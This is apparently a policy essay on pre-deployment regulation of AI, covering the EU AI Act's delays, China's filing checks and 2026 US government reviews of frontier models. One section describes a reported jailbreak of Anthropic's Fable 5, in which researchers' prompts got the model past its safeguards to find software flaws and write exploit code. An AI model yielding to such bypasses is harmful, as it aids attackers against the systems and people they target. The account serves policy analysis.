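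The rules have become looser in some ways and stricter in others. In June 2025 NHTSA gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. Since July 2026 California has let police send the company a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, because there is no driver to ticket. Texas used to let driverless cars operate without a special permit, but a 2025 law requires companies to get state authorisation, which officials can suspend.

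Staged release is easier to judge for driverless taxis than for most AI systems. A city can count the miles they drive, compare their crashes with those of human drivers, and limit a company to a few neighbourhoods. The medical assistant could be judged in almost the same way, by counting its answers and comparing its mistakes with those of telephone nurses. For a general-purpose model, nobody has agreed on what to count or what human performance to compare it with.

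### Computer security

In 1983 the US Defense Department published the Orange Book, named for its cover, which set criteria for judging whether a computer system could protect secrets. Its ratings ran from D, for minimal protection, to A1, which required a mathematical model of the system's security and a formal argument that the design matched the model. Government evaluators often took years to rate a system.

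Microsoft's Windows NT 3.5 received a middling security rating, C2, in July 1995, after Microsoft had already released the next version. The evaluators had examined the system without a network connection, just as most buyers were about to connect their computers to the internet. The rating was accurate, but few people would use the product in the form that was evaluated.

The Common Criteria, an international standard, replaced the Orange Book around the end of the 1990s. Commercial laboratories, paid by the product's maker, took over most of the evaluations, and many governments agreed to recognise each other's certificates. Windows 2000 was certified in October 2002, more than two and a half years after it went on sale and a year after its successor, Windows XP, went on sale. The requirements assumed that users were not hostile and that attacks would be casual. Less than a year after the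 certification, the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in both Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Customers who installed the security update to stop it were, strictly speaking, no longer running the certified version.

Of these industries, this one had the problems most like those of frontier AI. Its products changed every few months, and attackers looked for whatever the evaluators had missed. The United States later moved to narrower requirements for each type of product, such as firewalls, so that a laboratory could finish an evaluation in months. Shorter evaluations helped with the pace of product changes, but they do little about attackers, because a certificate records what one team failed to break in a limited time, and everyone else can keep trying afterward.

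### What AI would need to borrow

In most of these cases, someone outside the company exposed the fault. Foreign doctors noticed the birth defects, university researchers measured the exhaust fumes, and a school district filmed the taxis. They could do so because the harm happened where outsiders could see it. Harm from chatbots is harder to see from outside, so a regulator would need the right to inspect the company's records, or at least a way for outside researchers to inspect them.

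The regulators who did well could also act without first proving harm. Kelsey rejected thalidomide because the company had not shown that it was safe, and the DMV stopped Cruise after one crash. The FAA waited for stronger evidence about the MAX, and a second plane crashed. A rule that makes the company justify continued use after a serious warning would work quite well for AI, and no one would need to list every hazard beforehand.

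The comparison fails because taxis and drugs have known uses, so a regulator can tell roughly where to look for trouble. That is much harder with a frontier model. Frontier models also change too quickly for a method that takes a median of 4.2 years to produce its first warning.

AI also differs from these industries in its worst possible outcomes. Many of their rules followed disasters, such as a poisonous medicine in 1937, thalidomide, and two airliner crashes. Each disaster was terrible for the people it reached, but it ended, and the survivors could change the law. Learning from disasters is tolerable when the danger is a wrong dose, but not when it is a pandemic. None of these industries has a record of certifying a product against a danger as large as a pandemic.

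## Why do regulators want clear rules before deployment?

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, without waiting for an AI disaster and more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Parliament and the national governments then had to add a chapter on general-purpose models, as the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) recounts. The law took effect on 1 August 2024 and gave companies up to three years to comply. Two years later, lawmakers postponed the most demanding duties because the tools for meeting them were still unfinished.

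### The reasons for settling the rules first

Regulators' official reasons for early rules are mostly about planning and fairness, so those reasons would still partly apply even if tests could not predict every harm.

A company that learns in 2024 what its hiring software must do by 2026 can design the software to comply from the start. If the rules arrive after launch, the company may have to collect new data, retrain the model and renegotiate its contracts. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus that amended the AI Act, gives "legal certainty" as a reason for several of its provisions. It also warns against "divergent enforcement", which could make a program that is legal in Portugal illegal in Austria.

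Written rules also restrict officials. The amended Act sets conditions on how the Commission's AI Office may demand information, inspect premises and impose fines, and the office may not avoid those conditions by relying on a more general power. A company in an unrelated dispute with the Commission can enforce them in court. This partly addresses Castro's concern about officials who can delay a product.

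The best argument for clear rules before deployment is that some people never find out that software has harmed them. A woman whom a program ranks 300th out of 400 job applicants gets the same polite rejection as the others who are turned down. She can't report harm she doesn't know about, so regulators who rely on oversight after release may learn nothing from her case. The AI Act will require employers to tell applicants when a high-risk system is helping to decide. It will also require public bodies to assess how such a system could affect people's rights before they use it. These duties give her a reason to ask questions, and they improve later monitoring.

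Regulators expect, as Collingridge did, to have less power over a product once it is widely used. The AI Act supports this expectation, because it exempts most high-risk systems already on sale when its duties take effect.

All these benefits depend on clear rules, and a company cannot plan around an instruction to keep risk "acceptable". The EU addressed this by having the law state what a system must achieve and harmonised standards explain how to achieve and measure it.

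### How a high-risk system reaches the market

Before selling a program that ranks job applicants, a company must work out whether the program is high-risk. AI is high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and product law already requires an outside assessment. It can also be high-risk if its use is on a list covering eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A program in a listed area can be exempt if it does only a narrow or preparatory task, such as converting CVs into one format. Programs that profile people cannot be exempt, and this includes programs that rank applicants.

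Makers classify their own systems, and much depends on what they say the product is for. The amended text bases a system's intended purpose on the maker's own instructions, advertising and technical documents (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The medical assistant would probably count as a medical device, because its maker sells it for questions about medicines. A general chatbot that answers the same question about paracetamol probably would not, if its maker never presents it as a medical product.

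If a clinic turns that chatbot into its own medical assistant, the clinic takes on the developer's duties. The developer must then give the clinic documents, information about known faults and technical access, unless it has clearly said that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. Without that help, the clinic may have to assess a model it knows very little about.

The next duty is risk management, which continues as long as the product is in use. The hiring company lists the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimates and reduces them, and tests the program against measures it chose beforehand. The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. That definition suits a measurable error rate much better than missed strokes.

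The company also writes a technical file on the program's data, design and tests, and keeps it for ten years so an authority can later check what the company knew at launch. The company has to set up a quality management system and build in automatic logs and a way for a person to overrule the program.

The maker then carries out the conformity assessment, which for this program involves no outsider. Makers of systems in seven of the eight listed areas follow a procedure called internal control, which does not involve a notified body, according to the text of the Act on SpringLex. The maker checks its own quality system and technical file. Under the annex reproduced in INNOQ's *Conformity Assessment Procedure*, it then declares "on its sole responsibility" that the program meets the law. It also adds the CE mark, which Europeans see on toys and kettles.

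Among the listed uses, only biometric systems may need assessment by a notified body. Their makers can choose internal control instead if they have fully applied harmonised standards, according to *Article 43* on the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's online guide. AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the relevant product law. Medical devices often need an outside assessment, but makers of some other products can assess their own if they follow the standards. So most high-risk systems will reach the European market through self-certification, without being examined by an official or outside assessor.

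Before selling the hiring program, the company enters it in an EU database, most of which is public. After the sale, it must collect evidence of how the program performs in use and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 10 if the system may have caused a death. A serious incident includes a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by the hiring program would count. This definition is far broader than California's. National authorities can also order a system withdrawn, and a maker that breaks its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

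A program needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that was not planned for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the program's purpose. Retraining the program to judge recorded interviews would probably qualify, but a small update might not. The company makes the first judgement about whether a change is substantial.

The procedure therefore works rather like a safety case that the company both writes and assesses. It still has value, because a false declaration is an offence that an authority can prove from the company's own file, but only if it inspects that file.

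### Lighter duties for the most capable models

The AI Act treats general-purpose models differently. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the cutoff in *Certified Safe*. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer does not need a conformity assessment or anyone's permission to release the model.

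A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Developers that sign it send the AI Office a report on a new model's risks before release, but they don't have to wait for an answer. They must also divide responsibility for risk within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that this management works. The Commission published it more than a year after the code because the division of responsibility still needed clarifying.

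A program that ranks job applicants thus faces a more formal check before release than a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. The difference is hard to justify by the size of the danger. A better justification is that experts know roughly how to test a hiring program for bias, but nobody can yet write a complete standard for a frontier model. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. It points developers to the code instead, though following the code does not create the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would.

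The looser duties have the large advantage of already being in force. They have applied to new models since August 2025, and the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) confirms that the Digital Omnibus did not suspend them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce them by fining a developer or requiring it to restrict or withdraw a model. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

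### The standards that did not arrive

The duties for high-risk systems had a fixed start date of 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, but the standards were late. In May 2023, before lawmakers had agreed on the Act, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025.

The first harmonised standard came out in October 2026, more than three years after the request. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) identifies it as EN 18286:2026, on quality management. It covers how a company organises its work, while the other standards were still unfinished. The Certification Working Group had noticed the same imbalance in early drafts in 2024.

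Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, blames the delay on the size of the committee, its need for consensus and a shortage of resources. He adds that the Commission wanted standards in areas with "no existing state of the art". A committee can record an agreed way to measure something more easily than it can invent one by a deadline. Still, the delay is not all due to AI. Smith's other examples include the European standard for cement, a well-understood material, whose revision has taken more than a decade.

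When the European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, it reported that member states were also late in designating the national authorities and assessment bodies that were supposed to apply the rules. This delay was most serious for biometric systems. Without harmonised standards, a maker of face-recognition software had to use a notified body, and it could not lawfully put a new product on the market if none was ready. Makers of radio equipment had faced a milder version of this problem. Until standards for some of their cybersecurity duties became available in 2025, nearly all of them had to plan for expensive outside assessments.

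The Commission first proposed that the duties would start once standards and guidance were available, with final dates in case they never were. CADE Project's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* called this "a moving target" for businesses, since the Commission could make the duties apply before the final dates. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. A Parliament spokesperson told the legal news service Out-Law that these would be clearer and more predictable.

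The Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. It delayed the duties for the listed uses by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by one year, to 2 August 2028. Companies had spent the previous eight months unsure whether they would have to comply that August, the uncertainty that early rules were supposed to prevent.

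### Were the rules premature?

On one reading, the EU tried to certify AI systems before it knew how. The law firm Taylor Wessing wrote that "it's hard to comply when you don't know what compliance looks like". The Commission argued that going ahead would have raised costs and slowed innovation. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for Parliament, reports that the Commission also concluded that companies' costs under the Act might be higher than it had first estimated. SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted no high-risk duties to apply until standards and guidance were available.

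This reading is right about biometric systems, where the law could have required an assessment that no one was able to carry out. It is weaker for hiring software, because harmonised standards are voluntary and the maker of a hiring program assesses its own work. The maker could have complied without a standard or a notified body, though with less assurance that an authority would agree that it had complied.

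On the other reading, the delay rewarded companies that had not prepared. Suppose one company spent €200,000 getting its hiring software ready for the August 2026 deadline, while a rival spent nothing. The rival now has another sixteen months to sell its software without meeting the duties.

It may have much longer, because of the exemption for systems already on the market. The law firm Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* notes that the delay also moves the exemption's cutoff. If the rival lawfully sells one copy before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without a conformity assessment, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. This exemption gives companies a reason to launch before the cutoff and then avoid major improvements. Redesigning the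 program to make its ranking fairer could make it subject to all the duties. The exemption will matter less for products that need frequent redesign, as many AI products do.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) took a position between these two. In a joint opinion, they accepted that some of the reasons for delay were "at least partially objective", but they feared for people's rights while AI was changing so fast. They asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency (EDPB and EDPS, 2026).

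Lawmakers postponed the high-risk requirements as a block, including the employer's duty to tell applicants that software is ranking them, even though employers don't need a technical standard to do that. In the meantime, applicants still have some protection under data protection and discrimination law, but those laws are much harder to use for someone who does not know that a program was involved.

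The Commission did not compare these options. It carried out no separate impact assessment because, it said, the changes were technical and left no alternatives that it "could meaningfully" test. Yet the authorities proposed one alternative and lawmakers adopted another. The Commission did estimate that the later dates would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. Even the higher figure is about 45 cents for each of the EU's 450 million residents. The Commission should have asked whether the protection those residents lost was worth more than that, although the answer is difficult to determine.

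The authorities had more success on registration. The Commission had wanted to let makers skip the public database if they decided that their product, though in a listed area, was not high-risk. The EDPB and EDPS warned that this would encourage companies to claim undeserved exemptions. The final law keeps the registration duty but shortens the form. Because makers classify their own products, registration is one of the few ways outsiders can notice a doubtful classification.

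Lawmakers also used the Digital Omnibus to ban apps that make realistic nude images of people without their consent, which the original Act had not specifically prohibited. These apps had spread since 2024, and the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. It also covers other systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. Lawmakers can therefore update rules set in advance as they see how AI is used, but in this case the update required new legislation and came after people had been harmed.

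There is also a dispute over who writes the remaining standards. Once a standard creates a presumption that a product is lawful, the people who write it are in effect writing part of the law. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process of developing standards more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

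### China's check before launch

Since 15 August 2023, China's interim measures on generative AI have required a check before launch for public services in mainland China that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes ordinary chatbots. The company must complete a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A company that uses a model only internally does not have to file.

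The company tests its own service and sends the results to the regulator's provincial office. Officials there also test the service before the national regulator makes the final decision. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials asked the models batches of questions, many of them about politics and President Xi Jinping. The procedure is called filing but works much like approval, because the company has to wait for the result before it opens the service to the public. An app that only connects to a model already on file can usually go through a simpler local registration.

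| Product | Who judges it before launch | When the AI duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring software (EU) | Its maker | 2 December 2027 |
| Face recognition (EU) | A notified body, or the maker if it fully applies harmonised standards | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical assistant (EU) | Usually a notified body, under medical device law | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose model with systemic risk (EU) | Its developer | 2 August 2025 for new models |
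| Public chatbot (China) | Its maker, then officials | 15 August 2023 |

China also imposed the duty before it had decided how to measure compliance, but the gap was short. Baidu opened its chatbot to the public about two weeks after the rules took effect. The national committee for cybersecurity standards published detailed test requirements six months later, in February 2024. They list 31 risks, from political content and discrimination to unreliable answers in medical services. A company must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and when it tests its service on a sample of 1,000, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of permitted ones.

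Levy and Perl want an authority to publish numbers like these, which a company can plan around. The numbers are also lenient, since a service that gave 100 bad answers to 1,000 test questions would pass. That error rate would be far too high for questions about paracetamol doses. The first category on the list is content that violates "core socialist values", so the procedure is partly a tool of censorship. A precise pass mark does not protect a company from arbitrary decisions if officials can choose what counts as a bad answer.

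China checks AI services before launch, yet hundreds have reached the market. According to the Cyberspace Administration, 302 services had completed the filing by the end of 2024, and the total had passed 600 by November 2025. These totals show only that the procedure can handle hundreds of products. They don't measure how safe those products are, and the regulator does not publish comparable figures for services that failed, gave up or waited for months.

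The check is also limited to services and doesn't cover the release of a model's weights. A Chinese company that needs clearance to offer a chatbot in Shanghai can still publish a powerful model for anyone abroad to download, as Zhipu did with the model that could build cyberattack tools.

On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as the news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). If those standards cover training and internal use, they could address theft and accidents that happen before a system is offered to the public. The planners will then face the same difficulty as the European committees, which is deciding what to measure at each stage.

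## What happens when a government reviews models without published criteria?

American officials spent the summer of 2026 deciding when new frontier models could go on sale, without publishing what they were measuring. In April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company held it back from general release. The Trump administration had promised to keep regulation from hindering the industry, but within three months of the announcement it had forced one company's models offline and was approving another company's customers.

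### From "proven safe" to a voluntary order

On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an executive order on models that could create security vulnerabilities. He wanted companies to release these models only after they had been "proven safe — just like an FDA drug" (Fortune, 2026). CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* says that technology companies and other parts of the White House resisted the idea. On 21 May, after the White House had invited executives to a signing ceremony, Trump postponed the order. He told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it" (Görgen, 2026, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*).

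The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June, does not require approval. Under the order, agencies must develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and help choose the "trusted partners" who get it early.

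The 30 days cover only the period before release to those partners, so the public may wait longer. If a developer handed over a model on 1 March, the partners could have it by 31 March, but the order sets no date for release to anyone else.

The order also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, cited this clause to reject comparisons with the FDA, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). According to an analysis in Just Security, the president could not lawfully have imposed licensing without statutory authority, and the order cites none. So on 2 June a developer could ignore the framework without breaking any rule. The government intervened in two releases before the framework was finished.

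### Nineteen days offline

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Protect Democracy (2026), a nonprofit that is suing for the government's records, alleges that the company had ninety minutes to comply.

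The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Sacks said that it made a cyber weapon operable, and that the administration used export controls only after Anthropic refused its request to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the bypass narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. The company reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese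 model Kimi K2.7, and that all eight produced the same demonstration.

If those tests were sound, much of the dispute was about which standard to apply. An authority can judge a model by whether it does something dangerous at all, or by how much it adds to what people can already do with other tools. The government should have acted against the other eight models too under the first standard, and had little reason to withdraw Fable under the second.

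The second standard is more sensible for a single decision, but it can fail over a series of them. Suppose the standard allows each new model to be 10 per cent more useful to attackers than the one before. No single release adds much, but after ten such increases attackers have a tool about 2.6 times as useful as the original. To prevent this, an authority would have to compare every model with a fixed baseline and tell developers what the baseline is.

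The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, for thousands of hours in total. Anthropic had warned at the launch that no safeguards were likely to stop every bypass. If officials had published a pass mark before 9 June, both sides would have known whether a narrow bypass was enough to keep the model off the market. Anthropic found out only after release, and argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new frontier models.

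Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day, 19 days after the order. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The intervention therefore led to a real fix, but whether that fix justified a worldwide shutdown depends on how dangerous the bypass was, which the two sides never agreed on.

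If the medical assistant had been running on Fable 5, its clinics would have lost it on a Friday evening without warning. The assistant's maker could have switched to Anthropic's older Opus 4.8, which the order did not affect, but might never have tested whether that model gave correct doses. The power to withdraw a model is safer to use if companies that depend on the model have already tested a replacement.

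### A scale for bypasses

Anthropic concluded that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. It began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that rates a bypass on four criteria: how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily someone else could find it.

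The Amazon bypass shows why the criteria alone would not be enough. By Anthropic's account, it scores low on the first two, because other models could do the same things and the technique was narrow. But Anthropic also described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and something that simple could score high on ease of use and ease of discovery. Two officials could agree on all four scores and still disagree about whether to withdraw the model, unless the scale also included a rule for combining the scores and a threshold for action.

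AI companies also have an obvious conflict of interest when they write the scale by which governments will judge them. They know the subject best, so a government should take their draft seriously, but it should decide for itself how much danger is acceptable.

### An export rule used as an off switch

Rozenshtein, a law professor, found the order's legal basis plausible but uncertain, partly because the government had not published it. He thinks Commerce probably relied on its power to send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires the company to have a licence for certain exports. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

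When someone abroad uses Fable, the model's weights stay on the company's servers. Export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet, and the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend them to remote access. The Commerce Department might argue instead that the model's answers are controlled technology. That argument is also doubtful, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, because the answers do not exist until a user asks for them. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so it remains unsettled whether export rules cover this kind of use.

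The legal uncertainty also matters for future cases. If a court ruled that remote use is not an export, the government would lose this off switch, perhaps during a much more serious emergency.

### A green light for GPT-5.6

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked the company to limit the model at first to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first such request to an American AI company before a launch. A source defended the request by saying that the model had "Mythos-like" abilities and officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model.

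On 26 June OpenAI gave about 20 companies access to GPT-5.6. It had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI judged that the model was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks. It accepted the limits as a temporary step but objected to making them permanent, because they also kept the model from people who defend computer systems.

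OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public 13 days later, on 9 July, after saying the government had given it a green light. Fortune reported that Sam Altman described the talks as a "collaborative back and forth" and said the company had made many changes.

Supporters of government review can fairly say that this one was quick. Officials could examine the model for about a month before the preview, and the extra delay was less than two weeks. The preview also resembled the staged release that advocates of iterative oversight recommend. But no one has published what result would have stopped the expansion. The release may have gone ahead because the model passed a demanding test, or because there was no particular test.

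### Is this licensing?

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government's reviews amount to a de facto licensing system. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) describes a framework that outsiders still could not read. He makes the fuller case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He argues that no single step creates a licensing system, but that the government now sets the standards for the most capable models and decides who gets them early and when the public gets them. After what happened to Anthropic, other developers know what they may risk by refusing a request.

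People who usually oppose AI regulation reached much the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the scheme an involuntary system of approval as early as 26 June. Adam Thierer, who argued against licensing in 2023, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

The administration's reply is partly persuasive. No published rule required OpenAI to get consent before launching, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar export controls on other models with comparable abilities. This weakens the claim that every developer faces an ongoing threat, but it also makes the treatment of Anthropic look more arbitrary. Conner himself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

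Licensing describes the GPT-5.6 release well, because the company showed officials the model, waited, and launched once they agreed. It describes the Fable case less well, because officials acted after release, which is closer to a withdrawal power. In both cases, the company's choice depends on what it expects to happen if it refuses. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) cites a source who said the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". A company that depends on officials' goodwill may find it as hard to refuse a request as to break a rule, and it has no written rule to hold the officials to.

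### What remains secret

By 3 August the administration had finished the framework. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, an official acknowledged that it was not classified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The White House showed the framework to selected companies the next day.

Some of the framework's contents leaked. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Several officials from different parts of the administration take part in each review. During the 30 days, the model must stay in a secure environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it. Outsiders still do not know which companies take part, how officials choose trusted partners, or what legal authority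 supports the reviews.

The strangest part of the framework is its exclusion of open models. Kimi K2.7, which can be downloaded, produced the same exploit as Fable 5, yet a model like it would not be covered. The framework reportedly states that nothing in it restricts open models once they are released. No government can recall the copies after release, which is a reason to review such models beforehand. A developer could currently avoid review by publishing its model's weights. Few companies would give away a valuable model just to avoid a 30-day review, but some publish their models for other reasons.

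Some secrecy is sensible, because a developer that knows the exact test questions can train its model to do well on them, and a detailed list of dangerous abilities might help attackers. Protect Democracy asks for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names, and the criteria for access, but not for the classified tests or thresholds. Knowing which official signs a decision or how a company can challenge it seems unlikely to help an attacker.

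Because the reviews are secret, they also produce little shared evidence of the kind the FDA publishes about drugs. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the main federal testing unit, to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out the June order. The reviews may have found important faults, but other developers and the public cannot learn from them unless the findings are published.

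A review can hurt companies through uncertainty as well as delay. If a published rule limited every review to 30 days, a developer could submit its model a month early and schedule the launch. If the rule were unpublished, a small developer might not even know that it covered its model. Semafor reported industry concern that companies not briefed on the framework would stay out because they knew too little about it. On 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a coalition's letter urging Trump to release the framework's text. In early November the administration was still refusing, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

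India made a similar mistake in public and corrected it much faster. On 1 March 2024, soon after a dispute over what Google's Gemini had written about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory in which it asked online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. The advisory did not define how much testing was enough or explain how to apply. Startups protested, and within days a minister said the advisory was meant for large platforms. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory, dropping the permission requirement and asking for labels warning that the output might be unreliable.

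The original advisory was badly drafted but public, so critics could identify the problem within hours and the ministry could fix it within two weeks. The American framework may be better written, but the only people who can check are a small group of companies that most need the government's goodwill.

### Auditors before standards

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The name is misleading because the administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, as *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) explains. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are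 due by 31 January 2027.

The auditors will therefore arrive a month before the standards. They can still do useful work in that month by checking whether companies follow their own rules. Suppose a company bars employees from using a new model until it has passed certain safety tests. The auditor picks 20 models that the company used internally, compares the test dates with the access logs, and finds that employees started using three of them too early. The auditor doesn't need a government standard to find this, or to check whether the safety team exists, whether it can delay a launch, and whether the company's incident reports match its records.

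The auditor cannot say whether the policy was strict enough. A company that requires one easy test and always runs it would get a better report than one that requires ten difficult tests and once skipped the tenth. If the audits became public, companies would have a reason to promise less. New York City's hiring audits had a related weakness because they set no pass mark.

So the early audits would be most valuable as a record of what each company does now. The people writing the January standards could use it to see which controls work and which are documented but not followed. But one month is very little time, and the standards may end up describing what the six companies already do. The companies could then comply easily, and the outside audits would look more reassuring than they are.

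### What Congress might put in its place

Four proposals in Congress, none of which has become law, would give the government statutory powers over frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three of them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place. The fourth, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar.

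| Proposal | What triggers government action | Who decides | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | A plan to release an advanced model | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Refuse approval |
| FRONTIER Act | A model judged dangerous | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Block the model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | A model judged dangerous, or capabilities growing too fast | A regulator in the Commerce Department, with evaluators inside companies | Block the model or require limits on the growth of capabilities |
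| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, or a listed "precursor" trait | Congress, through the list, and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Enforce a ban and a pause in advanced AI development |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to an FDA for AI. It would require developers to get permission before release, which the administration insists it does not require, but the Act would at least put that duty in a public law. However, a law can require approval without including the list of requirements that *Certified Safe* found missing, and the regulator would then have to use its judgement.

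The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. That avoids writing today's imperfect tests into law, but it could lead to another dispute like the one over Fable 5. If a regulator blocks a model because someone has found a narrow bypass, the developer will again ask why a rival's model with the same weakness is still on sale. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing the reasons for each decision and keeping later decisions consistent with them.

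The SAFE AI draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see a model long before its release. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which should give companies a reason to look for faults that the evaluators miss. Most of its provisions would start 18 months after passage. If Congress had passed the draft on 12 June 2026, the day of the order against Anthropic, those provisions would have started in December 2027, when Fable 5 would have been long out of date. The delay would give the regulator time to hire people and develop tests, but without interim powers, officials would have to rely on improvised measures in the meantime.

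Sanders and Casar would write the prohibited traits into the law, so developers could read the list and an official could not quietly add to it. But *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) argues that the list's definitions would cover systems people already use. Correcting a bad definition would take another act of Congress. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. That target is clearer, but AI already writes much of the code at the leading companies, so a law would still have to define how much AI help counts as recursive self-improvement.

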